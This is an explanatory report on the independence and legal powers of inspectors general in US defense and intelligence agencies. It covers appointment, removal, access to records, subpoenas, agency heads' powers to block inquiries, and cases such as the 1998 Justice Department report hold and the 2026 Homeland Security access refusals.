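# The Independence of Inspectors General in US Defense and Intelligence Agencies

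## What is an inspector general, and what makes one independent?

An inspector general (IG) heads an office that audits and investigates the US government agency it belongs to, and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. In *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which is Congress's research staff, counts 70 such offices established by statute, in agencies ranging from cabinet departments to small boards and commissions.

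Several inspectors general (IGs) oversee US defense and intelligence agencies. The Inspector General of the Department of Defense (DoD IG) covers the whole department, which has also used the name Department of War since 2025. Four intelligence agencies inside the department also have their own IGs: the National Security Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The CIA has one too. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC IG) works in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who heads the intelligence agencies as a group.

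### Reporting to the agency head and to Congress

Most inspectors general (IGs) work under the Inspector General Act of 1978, now part of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. The Act places each IG under the "general supervision" of the agency head, and no one ranked below the agency head's deputy may supervise the IG. It also gives the IG the job of keeping both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about problems. The IG therefore works under the head of the agency being examined while also informing Congress about that agency.

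That is an odd position, and people doubted early on that anyone could hold it. Charles Bowsher, then head of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, said at a hearing printed as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *S. 1818-To Establish an Independent Inspector General* (1988) that he had wondered whether an IG could keep a good working relationship with the agency head while also reporting to Congress. After ten years, he thought it had gone quite well, with a little tension.

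An inspector general (IG) sends two kinds of report to Congress through the agency head, whom they may embarrass. Twice a year, the IG gives the agency head a report on the office's work. The agency head has 30 days to pass it to Congress and may attach comments but may not alter the text. When an IG finds something "particularly serious or flagrant", the IG reports it to the agency head immediately, and the agency head must forward that report, known as a seven-day letter, to Congress within seven days.

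An IG can recommend changes but cannot order an agency to make them. The agency decides whether to act, and the IG's next semiannual report lists the recommendations it has not carried out. Some of this weakness is deliberate. *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General* (Kaiser 1989) notes that the 1978 Act forbids agency heads to give their IGs responsibility for running programs. An IG who ran a program would eventually have to audit their own decisions. But without that authority, an IG's findings matter only if the agency head, a prosecutor, or a congressional committee acts on them.

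### Audits, evaluations and investigations

IG offices do three main kinds of work. They conduct performance audits, usually of a whole program, to determine whether it works, complies with the law and has sound internal controls. They conduct evaluations, which some offices call inspections, to answer similar questions about something smaller, such as one facility or one aspect of a program. They conduct investigations to determine whether a particular employee, contractor or grantee did something wrong.

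The Department of Veterans Affairs IG used audits, inspections and investigations on the same problem, according to the Congressional Research Service. Auditors studied waiting times across a regional network of hospitals, inspectors looked at access to care in one medical center, and investigators pursued staff at one center who had allegedly falsified waiting times to meet their targets.

Auditors must follow GAO's government auditing standards, which require more evidence and documentation than the standards for evaluations do. An investigation can lead directly to a prosecution or a firing, whereas an audit normally ends in recommendations. Audits therefore work better when a program is badly designed but nobody has broken a rule.

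### How Congress created the office

A few IGs predate the 1978 Act. Congress put one in the State Department in 1959, and the Kennedy administration created another at Agriculture in 1962. But the model for the Act came from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where congressional investigators in the 1970s found widespread mismanagement and a weak internal audit staff. They proposed putting all the department's auditors and investigators under one official who would report directly to the secretary and run no programs. Congress did so in 1976, added an IG at the new Department of Energy in 1977, and created 12 more with the 1978 Act. The Senate committee behind the Act saw a conflict of interest in having auditors work for the managers whose programs they audited. The Defense Department got its IG in 1982.

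June Gibbs Brown, the DoD IG, told the 1988 hearing that every agency had testified against having an IG before it got one. Sherman Funk, the State Department's IG, corrected her, saying that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had asked for one.

The CIA resisted an independent IG the longest. It had an in-house IG from 1952, but the director chose that person and could dismiss them at will. In 1976 the Senate's Church Committee, which was investigating abuses by the intelligence agencies, criticized the office but did not recommend an independent one, because it feared that presidential appointment would make the post political. US officials later secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted money from the sales to rebels in Nicaragua, in what became known as the Iran-Contra affair. The congressional committees that investigated the affair concluded in 1987 that the CIA's IG office seemed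 to have lacked "the manpower, resources or tenacity" to find key facts that other investigators had found.

Senator Arlen Specter proposed that the CIA have an IG appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. William Webster, the CIA's director, opposed the proposal. His most serious argument was that foreign informants and allied intelligence services might stop sharing secrets if an official outside the director's full control could see them, even if their fear was unjustified. He also thought subpoenas would be useless against a contractor whose link to the CIA was secret, because enforcing one would mean going to court. He had already enlarged the in-house IG office and raised its rank, and he asked for time to show that this would be enough.

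Bowsher answered that GAO knew of no agency, including Defense and State, where a statutory IG had weakened security. He admired Webster's reforms but asked whether they would still be in place in five or ten years. This seems the better argument, because a reform that depends on a good director tends to last only as long as that director stays.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence nevertheless gave Webster his trial period. In *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Years 1990 and 1991 for Intelligence Activities* (1989), it judged the in-house office's work "uneven" and blamed the institution rather than its staff. CIA officers rotated through the office without investigative training, then returned to the divisions they had just inspected. On 7 November 1989, senators voted 64 to 34 to set aside a motion to strike the IG from the bill (Voteview, *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 289*).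 The resulting law was a compromise. Kaiser found the new IG stronger than the old in-house one but weaker than IGs elsewhere, with no subpoena power at first. Congress also let the director halt an inquiry on national security grounds if the director explained why to the intelligence committees.

The IC IG came two decades later, in the intelligence authorization act of October 2010, and replaced an IG who covered only the DNI's own office. Agency IGs had trouble with problems that involved several agencies. In *Intelligence Authorization Bill*, a Senate speech, Rockefeller (2010), a former chairman of the intelligence committee, added that problems in secret agencies "can often escape scrutiny" in a way that problems in public ones do not. He told the Senate that the new IG could inspect any activity in any intelligence agency. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National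 Defense*, is narrower. It covers programs and activities "within the responsibility and authority" of the DNI, which leaves room to argue about where that authority ends.

### The parts of independence

No law defines an IG's independence. GAO once described independence as largely a state of mind, which is probably true but hard for an outsider to check. Funk made a similar point to the senators in 1988, saying that legal protections insulate an IG but cannot help one who is willing to give independence up. An outsider can check the protections, and the six that matter most cover who appoints the IG, who can remove the IG, what the IG may see, who chooses the inquiries, who controls the staff and money, and where the reports go.

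The president appoints half of the 70 statutory IGs, with the Senate's consent, and agency heads appoint the other half. The DoD IG, the CIA's IG and the IC IG are presidential appointees, as are the IGs of the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office since a 2014 change in the law. The heads of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency still appoint their own. Gary Kepplinger, a former GAO general counsel, argued that an IG is more independent the further the appointing official is from the agency under audit. The Church Committee's concern about politics weighs against presidential appointment, most strongly where the president personally cares about the program. The law requires presidents to choose IGs for integrity and ability, without regard to party. It also requires the IC IG to have experience in intelligence or national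 security, which makes for a competent IG but also one who may know the people under inspection well.

IGs' weakest protection is against removal. The president can dismiss any presidentially appointed IG without proving misconduct. The Congressional Research Service (2024) places the rules somewhere between removal without limits and removal only for cause. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons specific to the case. For the IC IG, that notice goes only to the intelligence committees. Congress can object during the notice period but cannot veto the dismissal. President Trump dismissed a group of IGs early in his second term without giving the required notice.

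An IG who is free to open an audit can do little without the agency's records. The 1978 Act gives IGs direct access to their agencies' records and forbids agency heads to block an audit or investigation. Defense and intelligence agencies are the main exception, since their heads hold a prohibition power, a legal power to stop an IG's inquiry or access on national security grounds. Workload also limits an IG's choice of inquiries. Congress orders some reviews by statute and requests others, which leaves an office less time to examine what its own staff find suspicious.

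Budget cuts can undermine an IG as dismissal can, while drawing less attention. IGs hire their own staff, and presidentially appointed IGs have their own line in the federal budget. They can also attach a comment to the president's budget request if it would leave them too little money to do the job properly. These protections don't guarantee adequate funding. The Congressional Research Service cites an early analysis finding that the output of some IG offices fell dramatically in the first half of fiscal year 2026, after budget and staff cuts across the executive branch. It also notes reporting that some IG offices now have political appointees in management posts below the IG, a sharp departure from past practice.

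Most IGs must post their audits and evaluations online within three days of sending them to the agency head, but the CIA's IG and the IC IG don't have to. Their outside readers are mainly the two congressional intelligence committees, so their independence depends on whether those committees read the reports and question the agency about them.

IGs also depend on a joint body, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which Congress created in 2008. CIGIE writes the standards for evaluations and investigations, organizes peer reviews among IG offices, suggests candidates for vacant IG posts, and investigates IGs accused of misconduct. Its members elect an IG as chair, though a senior official of the White House budget office serves as executive chair. Withholding CIGIE's funds can disrupt IGs' work without any IG being dismissed. In September 2025 the budget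 office declined to release the council's appropriated funds, and the council effectively shut down for more than a month. The public website that collects IG reports went offline, as did several IG offices' own sites and some of the online forms for reporting fraud.

### Classification and closed programs

The US government classifies information at three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much harm its disclosure could do. A clearance makes a person eligible to see information up to a given level, but they can see a particular document only if whoever controls the information judges that they also have a "need to know".

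Officials divide the most sensitive intelligence into compartments, each requiring its own approval in addition to a clearance, so an analyst cleared for one intercept program may know nothing about another. A special access program applies the same idea to a whole classified program, often a weapon or an operation, so only people on a list are allowed to know about it, whatever clearance others hold. To join the list, a person must be "read in", which normally means that an official responsible for the program approves them, they sign a secrecy agreement, and someone briefs them on the program.

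An IG's staff can therefore all hold Top Secret clearances and still lack access to some compartmented programs. Two witnesses at the 1988 hearing disagreed about how much access Defense's IG had. Brown testified that her staff at Defense were read into the most sensitive programs as needed. Webster, who had not heard her testimony, told the senators he understood that Defense's IG had severely limited access to compartmented information. They may both have been right, because an office can get access to every program it asks about and still be unaware that others exist.

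Inspectors general (IGs) have also been suggested as possible auditors of a state-run or state-directed project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Such a project would probably be secret from the press, the public and most of Congress, and IGs are among the few officials whom the law already places inside secret agencies and requires to report to someone outside them.

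## What powers does the law give defense and intelligence inspectors general?

The IC IG and the CIA's IG each have their own statute in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers national security. The Inspector General Act governs the DoD IG, the IGs of the four defense intelligence agencies, and the IG of the Energy Department, which builds the country's nuclear weapons. Special sections of the Act add or remove powers for particular departments.

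All of these IGs have a broad right to see their agencies' records. They differ more in their powers to question people, deal with a refusal, and go to Congress without going through the agency head. All are also subject to a prohibition power held by the DNI, the CIA's director, the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Energy, depending on the office.

### The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community

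The IC IG works under the DNI's supervision. *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, section 3033 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, gives the IC IG direct access to all records that relate to the programs the office oversees. The IG also has access to any employee of an intelligence agency or its contractors whose help the work requires. If an employee or contractor fails to cooperate, the DNI or another senior official must take administrative action, which can include firing the employee or ending the contract.

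The IC IG can inspect any intelligence agency and enter any place the agency occupies, but must give the agency's head reasonable notice and coordinate with the agency's own IG.

Under section 3033, the level of classification or compartmentation "shall not, in and of itself, provide a sufficient rationale" for denying the IC IG access to records. For example, if a program manager tells an auditor that a file belongs to a compartment the auditor has never heard of, the manager must still hand over the file or give another reason for refusing.

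The words "in and of itself" allow other reasons for refusing access. The manager might argue that the file has nothing to do with the audit, that the program falls outside the DNI's responsibility, or that this particular auditor lacks the clearance to read it. A missing clearance could cause the most trouble. The IC IG must make sure that staff hold suitable clearances but does not control other officials' security decisions about them, so an official could accept the IG's right to a file and still dispute who in the IG's office may open it.

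People without the necessary clearance can also give classified information to the IC IG. Under a provision Congress added in December 2024, the law treats the disclosure as authorized if they follow the security procedures. A former contractor whose clearance has lapsed could therefore describe a program to the IG without breaking a secrecy agreement.

The IC IG can subpoena documents, data and physical objects from private parties, and a federal district court can order a party that ignores the subpoena to comply. The subpoena power does not cover testimony or government agencies, including the intelligence agencies the office inspects. The law also bars the IC IG from issuing a subpoena on an intelligence agency's behalf, so an agency cannot get a private company's records by asking the IG to demand them.

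The IC IG needs the DNI's agreement to ask another federal, state or local agency for information. This condition is odd because the office may be examining the DNI's own staff.

The IC IG sends a classified semiannual report, with an unclassified version where appropriate, through the DNI to the congressional intelligence committees. The IG must certify in the report whether the office has had full and direct access to all relevant information. This requirement gives an IG who lacked such access a regular opportunity to tell Congress without starting a public dispute.

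Some matters don't go through the DNI at all. The IC IG must notify the intelligence committees immediately when any of these things happens:

- The IG and the DNI cannot settle a difference that affects the IG's duties.
- An inquiry focuses on a current or former senior intelligence official.
- The IG has to report such an official to the Justice Department for a possible crime.
- The Justice Department tells the IG whether it will prosecute such an official.
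- The IG has tried every alternative and still cannot get significant documents.

This list is one of the stronger protections in the statute because it covers the situations in which an agency head would have the most reason to delay a report. The DNI must also give the committees any IG report that the chairman, vice chairman or ranking minority member of either committee requests. The senior member of the minority party can therefore obtain a report without the chairman's support.

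### The CIA's inspector general

The CIA's IG works under the agency's director and has mostly the same powers as the IC IG. The CIA's IG has access to the agency's records, its employees and its contractors' employees, and can subpoena documents, except from government agencies. The IG must also notify the intelligence committees directly in the same kinds of situation as the IC IG.

The CIA IG's statute in the U.S. Code, unlike the IC IG's, has no sentence about classification or compartments. The right to "all records" is just as broad, but the omission gives an official who wants to refuse slightly more room to argue. When an employee or contractor fails to cooperate, the CIA director may punish them, whereas the law requires the DNI to ensure that someone acts. The CIA IG is freer to ask other agencies for information, because in 2010 Congress removed the requirement to get the director's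 agreement first. The IC IG must still get such agreement.

The two statutes also define senior officials differently. The CIA statute lists posts such as the deputy director and the directors of the clandestine service and of science and technology, along with any post that requires Senate confirmation. A list of job titles goes out of date when an agency reorganizes, and Congress had to replace this one in 2010. The IC IG statute's definition should last longer because it covers the head of any intelligence agency and anyone in a post that the president or the DNI fills.

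Both IGs must report possible federal crimes to the Attorney General and give their director a copy of the report. An IG who suspects people close to the director therefore cannot keep the report from them for long.

### The Defense Department's inspector general

The DoD IG works under the general supervision of the Secretary of Defense and cannot be an active or reserve member of the armed forces. When an audit needs intelligence or certain other sensitive information, section 408 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, puts the IG under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control."

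The DoD IG's right to records comes from section 406, which applies to IGs across the government. It gives them timely access to all records available to their agency, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Apart from some grand jury material, which the Attorney General controls, the only exception in the U.S. Code is for a statute that expressly mentions the IG and limits the IG's access. This exception covers the provision that gives the secretary the prohibition power, but not ordinary secrecy laws.

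This puts the DoD IG in much the same position as the IC IG, though section 406 does not mention compartments. If an agency cannot refuse to provide a record because of an ordinary secrecy law, it should not be able to refuse because of a compartment, which is usually based on an executive order and agency rules.

Section 406 has two gaps. It covers records "available to" the agency, which may leave out papers that exist only in a contractor's files. It also lets IGs request information and assistance but gives them no right of access to people.

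Like other IGs, the DoD IG can subpoena documents from a contractor but not from a federal agency. The DoD IG can also subpoena testimony from witnesses who are not federal employees, after giving the Attorney General seven days' notice. It can therefore subpoena an engineer at a defense company to testify, but not the federal official who manages the company's contract. It can probably subpoena former officials too, since they are no longer federal employees.

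When anyone unreasonably refuses a request, an IG under the Act reports the refusal to the agency head. Under a 2022 amendment, the IG must also notify Congress if the information has still not arrived 30 days later. This rule is easy to miss because Congress amended the old Act four days before re-enacting the whole text in Title 5, and the amendment appears only in a note to the printed section.

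Reporting under the Inspector General Act is more open than reporting by the Intelligence Community IG or the CIA's IG. An IG under the Act sends each document that recommends corrective action to both the agency head and the congressional committees of jurisdiction. The IG's semiannual report must describe any attempt by the agency to interfere with the IG's independence. Under the U.S. Code, such interference includes budget limits designed to weaken the office and significant delays in providing information.

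The law also sets deadlines for the agency's response. The agency head has six months to decide what to do about an audit finding and 12 months from the date of the audit report to finish doing it. If the agency misses the 12-month deadline, the IG must list the matter in every semiannual report to Congress until the agency finishes. Each report also includes an annex on completed contract audits with significant findings, such as more than $10 million in unsupported or questionable costs.

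### The defense intelligence agencies and the Energy Department

The Act's ordinary rules on records, document subpoenas and reports apply to the IGs of the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office. The U.S. Code gives nearly the same powers to the IGs of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom their agencies' directors appoint. But these two IGs are funded from their agencies' own accounts, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this may make the money easier to move elsewhere.

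The Energy Department's IG is a presidential appointee who works under the Secretary of Energy. The IG has the Act's ordinary access to records and can subpoena documents from the department's contractors. The Attorney General can authorize IGs covered by the Act, and their investigators, to carry firearms, make arrests and conduct searches under a warrant. Some offices, including Energy's, can receive these powers without a prior finding that they need them.

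These five IGs have neither the DoD IG's power to subpoena testimony nor an express right of access to employees. This follows from the U.S. Code's *Rule of construction of special provisions*, under which a special section applies only to the agency it names and nobody may infer anything about other agencies from it. The five agencies' own rules may require employees to cooperate, but the agencies can change those rules. The DoD IG covers the whole department and could presumably subpoena outside witnesses in an inquiry into one of its intelligence agencies, subject to the secretary's control.

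### Lawyers and staff

Each of these IGs can get legal advice that is independent of the agency's general counsel. Disputes over access are often about what a statute means, and an IG who relied on the agency's general counsel would be taking advice from the other side's lawyer. The DoD IG has the strongest arrangement because the IG appoints and can dismiss a general counsel who has no other client. The IC IG, the CIA's IG and the two IGs whom agency heads appoint can each hire a counsel or borrow one from another IG or from CIGIE. The U.S. Code's *Appointments* requires the remaining IGs to take advice from a counsel who reports to them or to another IG. An IG's counsel cannot overrule the agency's lawyers but can tell the IG when they have misread the law.

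The IC IG and the CIA's IG choose their own staff and have the final say on most personnel decisions. But they must follow their directors' policies, and their directors allocate their money and posts, so a director can leave the office understaffed even without the power to veto a particular auditor. Both IGs must also build a "career cadre" of staff, which seems to be a response to the CIA's old practice of rotating officers through the IG's office.

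IGs under the Act hire under civil service rules, and some personnel laws treat each office as a separate agency with the IG at its head. These IGs can also hire outside experts by the day and contract for audits and studies. The IC IG can do the same, but can pay an expert no more than the daily equivalent of the top rate for GS-15, the highest grade on the main federal pay scale. This cap could make it hard to hire specialists whom private companies pay far more.

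### The offices compared

| Office | Appointed by | Supervised by | Records and people | Subpoenas | Counsel | Reports to Congress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IC IG | President, with Senate consent | DNI | All related records; staff of agencies and contractors; compartmentation alone no bar | Documents, but not from government agencies | Own or borrowed | Semiannual and seven-day reports through the DNI; direct notice of blocked documents and senior-official cases |
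| CIA IG | President, with Senate consent | CIA director | All related records; staff of the CIA and its contractors | Documents, but not from government agencies | Own or borrowed | Same pattern, through the CIA director |
| DoD IG | President, with Senate consent | Secretary of Defense or deputy | All records available to the department; no express right to staff | Documents, but not from federal agencies; testimony, but not from federal employees | Own general counsel | Semiannual and seven-day reports through the secretary; recommendations direct |
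| National Security Agency and National Reconnaissance Office IGs | President, with Senate consent | Agency director or deputy | All records available to the agency; no express right to staff | Documents, but not from federal agencies | Own or another IG's | Same pattern, through the agency director |
| Defense Intelligence Agency and National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency IGs | Agency director | Agency director | All records available to the agency; no express right to staff | Documents, but not from federal agencies | Own or borrowed | Same pattern, through the agency director |
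| Energy Department IG | President, with Senate consent | Secretary of Energy or deputy | All records available to the department; no express right to staff | Documents, but not from federal agencies | Own or another IG's | Same pattern, through the secretary |

Each of these rights is subject to the agency head's prohibition power, or, for the four defense intelligence agencies, the Secretary of Defense's.

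### An example: two requests for the same test records

Suppose the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency pays a company to build software that finds missile launchers in satellite photographs. The company tests the software, keeps the results and gives the agency a copy. An auditor from the IC IG's office suspects the software misses more launchers than the agency has admitted and asks both the company and the agency for the complete test records.

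If the company refuses, the IC IG can interview its engineers and ask the DNI to act against the company, which might lose its contract. The IG can also subpoena the records and, if the company ignores the subpoena, ask a court to enforce it. William Webster's old objection still has some force, because a court case might expose a contractor whose work for the government is secret. But most companies would probably hand over the records long before a case reached court.

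The IC IG has just as broad a right to the agency's copy, and the agency cannot refuse merely because the tests belong to a compartment. But the IG cannot subpoena the agency, and section 3033 gives the IG no way to take it to court. The IG can complain to the DNI, who can have uncooperative employees disciplined. If that fails, the IG must notify the intelligence committees, and the outcome then depends on how hard they press the agency.

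The DoD IG's subpoena power would also cover the company but not the government. After giving the Attorney General a week's notice, the IG could make the company's engineer testify about the tests, but could not subpoena a government employee who had watched them. If the agency withheld its records, the IG would report this to the Secretary of Defense and, if the records were still missing after 30 days, to Congress.

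The IGs' legal powers are therefore weaker against the agencies they examine than against outsiders. One likely reason is that enforcing an IG's subpoena against an agency would require a court to settle a dispute between two parts of the executive branch, both of which answer to the president. If an agency withholds a file, an auditor may be able to subpoena it from a contractor, unless the agency ran the tests itself and kept the only copy.

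### Which inspector general takes a case

The agency's own IG, the DoD IG and the IC IG could all take the satellite software case. When the IC IG and another IG could both take a case, section 3033 requires them to decide quickly which of them will do it. They can ask for help from the Intelligence Community Inspectors General Forum, which includes all the IGs who oversee an intelligence agency. The IC IG chairs the Forum, and members also use it to share news of their work and discuss problems of access. Whoever takes a case must send the results to the other IGs who could have taken it.

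The Forum has no authority over its members, so it cannot impose a decision. If the IGs still disagree, they must put the question to the DNI and the head of the other department or agency. In the satellite case, a dispute between the IC IG and the DoD IG would go to the DNI and the Secretary of Defense, and section 3033 has no rule for resolving a disagreement between those two. For IGs in general, by contrast, Congress gave the job of resolving such disputes to CIGIE in 2016.

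This is a weak point in the design because agency heads with an interest in the outcome could choose the IG they expect to be less demanding, or delay the choice. IGs who foresee this have good reason to settle the matter among themselves.

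## When can an agency head keep an inspector general out of a classified program?

Agency heads generally may not block an IG's work, but Congress made an exception for the Secretary of Defense in 1982 and has since added more. In 1989 Kaiser counted four agency heads who could stop their IGs, at Defense, Justice, Treasury and the CIA. GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) listed seven. Since then, the DNI and the Secretary of Energy have gained the power to prohibit IG work, and the Secretary of Defense now has a separate power to do so over the IGs of the four defense intelligence agencies.

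An agency can also keep an IG out without using any of these powers. Its officials can fail to mention a program or never read the IG's staff into it. The little public evidence available suggests that this is more common than using the powers.

### The five powers

The Director of National Intelligence can stop the Intelligence Community's inspector general from starting, carrying out or finishing any investigation, inspection, audit or review. Under the U.S. Code, the director must determine that this is necessary to protect "vital national security interests of the United States". The CIA director has the same power over the CIA's inspector general, subject to the same test, and can also block a subpoena.

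The Secretary of Defense's power over the DoD IG covers fewer subjects. In the U.S. Code it applies only to work that requires access to information about:

- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence
- counterintelligence
- criminal investigations related to national security that other parts of the department are conducting
- other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security.

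For these subjects the secretary can stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena, or refuse access to the information. The test is whether this is necessary to preserve "the national security interests of the United States", and it omits the word "vital". It is hard to say how much that omission matters, since the secretary decides whether the test is met. The last item on the list probably matters more. The government classifies information as Secret when its disclosure could seriously damage national security, so a secretary could argue that most of the department's secret programs fall under that item.

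The U.S. Code has a different rule for the IGs of the four defense intelligence agencies. The Secretary of Defense can stop their audits and investigations on any subject, or deny them information, but must first consult the DNI and meet the "vital" test.

The Secretary of Energy can withhold some information from the inspector general but cannot cancel an audit. This power, set out in the U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy*, covers intelligence, counterintelligence, nuclear safeguards information and Restricted Data, the legal category for secrets about nuclear weapons and the making of nuclear material. The secretary must find that withholding the information is necessary to protect national security or to prevent "significant impairment" of national security interests. The inspector general could continue the audit with the remaining information,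 but an audit of a warhead program would find little without any Restricted Data.

None of the five powers requires approval from a court or Congress, and none has a time limit. However, the Secretary of Defense can stop the DoD IG, and the CIA director can stop the CIA's IG, only after the IG has decided to take the step being blocked. This seems to rule out a standing order that puts a program off limits in advance. The wording of the DNI's power does not include this condition.

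### Who tells Congress, and when

Suppose the DNI, the Secretary of Defense and the Secretary of Energy each shut their IG out of a program on Monday, 4 January 2027 (day 0).

The DNI must send the two intelligence committees a statement of reasons by day 7, 11 January. The DNI must notify the IC IG at the same time and provide a copy of the statement, unless the copy would expose intelligence sources or methods. The IC IG can then send the committees comments. The CIA director would have to follow the same steps, as would the Secretary of Defense after stopping the IG of one of the four defense intelligence agencies. The Secretary would also have to send the statement to the Armed Services committees.

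If the secretary stops the DoD IG, the IG writes to Congress before the secretary does. The IG's statement is due by day 30 (3 February) and goes to the Armed Services committees and the two general oversight committees, Senate Homeland Security and House Oversight. The secretary has 30 days from that statement to give reasons, so Congress might not get them until day 60 (5 March). The IG can bring the secretary's deadline forward to day 31 by submitting the statement on day 1.

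The DoD IG must also send a statement if the secretary uses the "authority, direction, and control" described earlier without banning anything. An order to leave one squadron out of an audit of operational plans would presumably require a statement.

The Secretary of Energy has until day 7 to give the inspector general (IG) written reasons. The IG then has 30 days to send Congress a statement, so it may arrive as late as day 37 (10 February). The Secretary never has to explain the decision to Congress directly.

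| Power | What the agency head can stop | Test | Who tells Congress | Latest day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNI over the IC IG | Any investigation, inspection, audit or review | Necessary to protect vital national security interests | DNI, with reasons | 7 |
| CIA director over the CIA IG | Any audit, inspection, investigation or subpoena | Same | CIA director, with reasons | 7 |
| Secretary of Defense over the DoD IG | Audits, investigations, subpoenas and access involving five kinds of information | Necessary to preserve national security interests | IG, then the secretary with reasons | 30, then 60 |
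| Secretary of Defense over the four defense intelligence agencies' IGs | Any audit or investigation, and access to information | Necessary to protect vital national security interests, after consulting the DNI | Secretary, with reasons | 7 |
| Secretary of Energy over the Energy IG | Access to nuclear and intelligence information | Necessary to protect national security or prevent significant impairment of its interests | IG | 37 |

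The intelligence committees learn of a blocked inquiry sooner, but their first account comes from the official who stopped it. The Defense procedure can take two months, which is a long time if the program is moving quickly, but it lets the IG describe the dispute before the secretary does.

Congress has no special power to lift a prohibition. *One Lantern in the Darkest Night* (Radsan, 2010), a study of the CIA's IG by a former CIA lawyer, notes that the agency's statute brings the congressional committees into disputes over the IG's access but gives them no specific way to settle those disputes. The committees would have to use their ordinary tools, such as hearings and the budget.

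### How often agency heads have used them

In 2009 GAO asked the IG offices of seven agencies, including Defense and the CIA, whether their agency head had ever used this power. Only the Justice Department's IG reported that it had been used, on one occasion.

That case began in 1996 with newspaper articles suggesting that US officials had protected cocaine dealers linked to the Contras, the Nicaraguan rebels whom the CIA had backed. Michael Bromwich, the Justice Department's IG, investigated for 15 months and wrote a 407-page report, which he planned to publish on 18 December 1997. One of its central figures was Danilo Blandon, a trafficker who had become an informant for the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Bromwich found no sign that the CIA had intervened in Blandon's case.

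According to the epilogue to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The CIA-Contra-Crack Cocaine Controversy* (1998), Bromwich learned ten days before the report's planned release that the DEA had put Blandon back to work in September. Blandon had told the traffickers he was now dealing with that he had informed on only one man, but the report showed that he had informed on many. On 23 January 1998, Attorney General Janet Reno used her prohibition power to hold the report back. She released it unchanged in July, after the drug investigation had ended.

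Reno (1998) said in *Statement of Attorney General Reno* that she had acted to protect an ongoing law enforcement operation. Bromwich accepted that this was her real reason. But he had argued at the time that much of Blandon's past as an informant was already public, and he complained that the DEA had resumed using Blandon as an informant without properly consulting his office. The delay also fed speculation about a cover-up, which Bromwich called groundless.

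Reno had an easier test to meet than a Secretary of Defense would, because the U.S. Code lets an Attorney General act simply to prevent the disclosure of certain sensitive information, such as an informant's identity. She also read her power broadly. The law let her stop an IG from "completing" an investigation, and she applied it to a report the IG had already signed. The Secretary of Defense's statute contains the same word, so a secretary could presumably hold back a finished report too.

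GAO's count is 17 years old and predates three of the five powers. Nobody seems to have published a newer one for Defense, Energy, the CIA or the DNI. That is only weak evidence that the powers have gone unused, because the DNI and the CIA director send their reasons to two committees in classified form, and an outsider might never hear about it.

### The dispute over "all records"

The 1978 Act gives IGs a right to "all records." For decades the Justice Department's IG interpreted this to include wiretap recordings, grand jury testimony and credit reports, and received them. In 2010 the FBI's lawyers began to object, because separate laws protect each of these materials and list who may see them, and the lists do not mention IGs.

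In July 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, largely agreed with the FBI. The office reasoned that when a specific law protects one kind of information, a general phrase such as "all records" in another law does not override it unless Congress clearly says so. The IG could still see most of the protected material, for example when a review concerned the department's criminal law enforcement, but could not see wiretap material for a review with little or no connection to that work.

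This was a reasonable way to read a statute, but it meant that the department's own lawyers would decide whether each of the IG's requests had a good enough purpose. The IG would have to justify an inquiry to the department it was investigating. The reasoning was also hard to limit to three laws, because many others protect particular kinds of information, including the one that covers Restricted Data.

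The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Inspectors General* (2016), published during the dispute, said Congress had to reconcile IGs' need for information with its own responsibility to protect national security information and active criminal investigations from improper release.

Congress mostly sided with the IGs. The Inspector General Empowerment Act, which became law on 16 December 2016, added the words that give IGs access "notwithstanding any other provision of law", with the narrow exceptions described earlier, such as a statute that names the IG.

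The same Act created the Secretary of Energy's prohibition power, apparently as part of a bargain. The law on nuclear secrets was no longer enough to keep the department's IG out, so the department needed a provision that named the IG. The Secretary of Defense's power has also grown. The U.S. Code (2010) let the secretary stop audits, investigations and subpoenas but did not mention access to information, which Congress added later.

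The 2016 wording does not apply to the IC IG or the CIA's IG, whose statutes have no "notwithstanding" clause. A lawyer who accepts the 2015 opinion could therefore still argue that the wiretap law bars the CIA's IG from getting a recording. The IC IG's rule about compartments wouldn't help, because the objection would not be based on classification.

### Refusals without a formal order

The fullest public account of how an agency can refuse an IG access is a letter to Congress dated 2 March 2026 from Joseph Cuffari, the IG of the Department of Homeland Security. It lists 11 refusals and is attached to a letter from Senator Peters (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security has a prohibition power similar to the Secretary of Defense's, but Cuffari wrote that no secretary had ever notified him of using it.

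Two of the refusals involved compartmented intelligence programs that belonged to other agencies, which had already approved access for Cuffari's office. Homeland Security's intelligence office only had to read the people in, which Cuffari called a "purely ministerial step", but it refused. One program held information for his review of how the Secret Service handles intelligence about threats, which he had opened after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The other was relevant to a criminal investigation.

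The other nine refusals concerned databases. Immigration and Customs Enforcement cut off the IG staff's access to a database they had used for about ten years. Some offices offered extracts instead of direct access, but an auditor who has only an extract cannot check whether it is complete. For one database needed in a criminal case, the department set conditions that would have required the IG to reveal details of the investigation to people who might have been connected to it.

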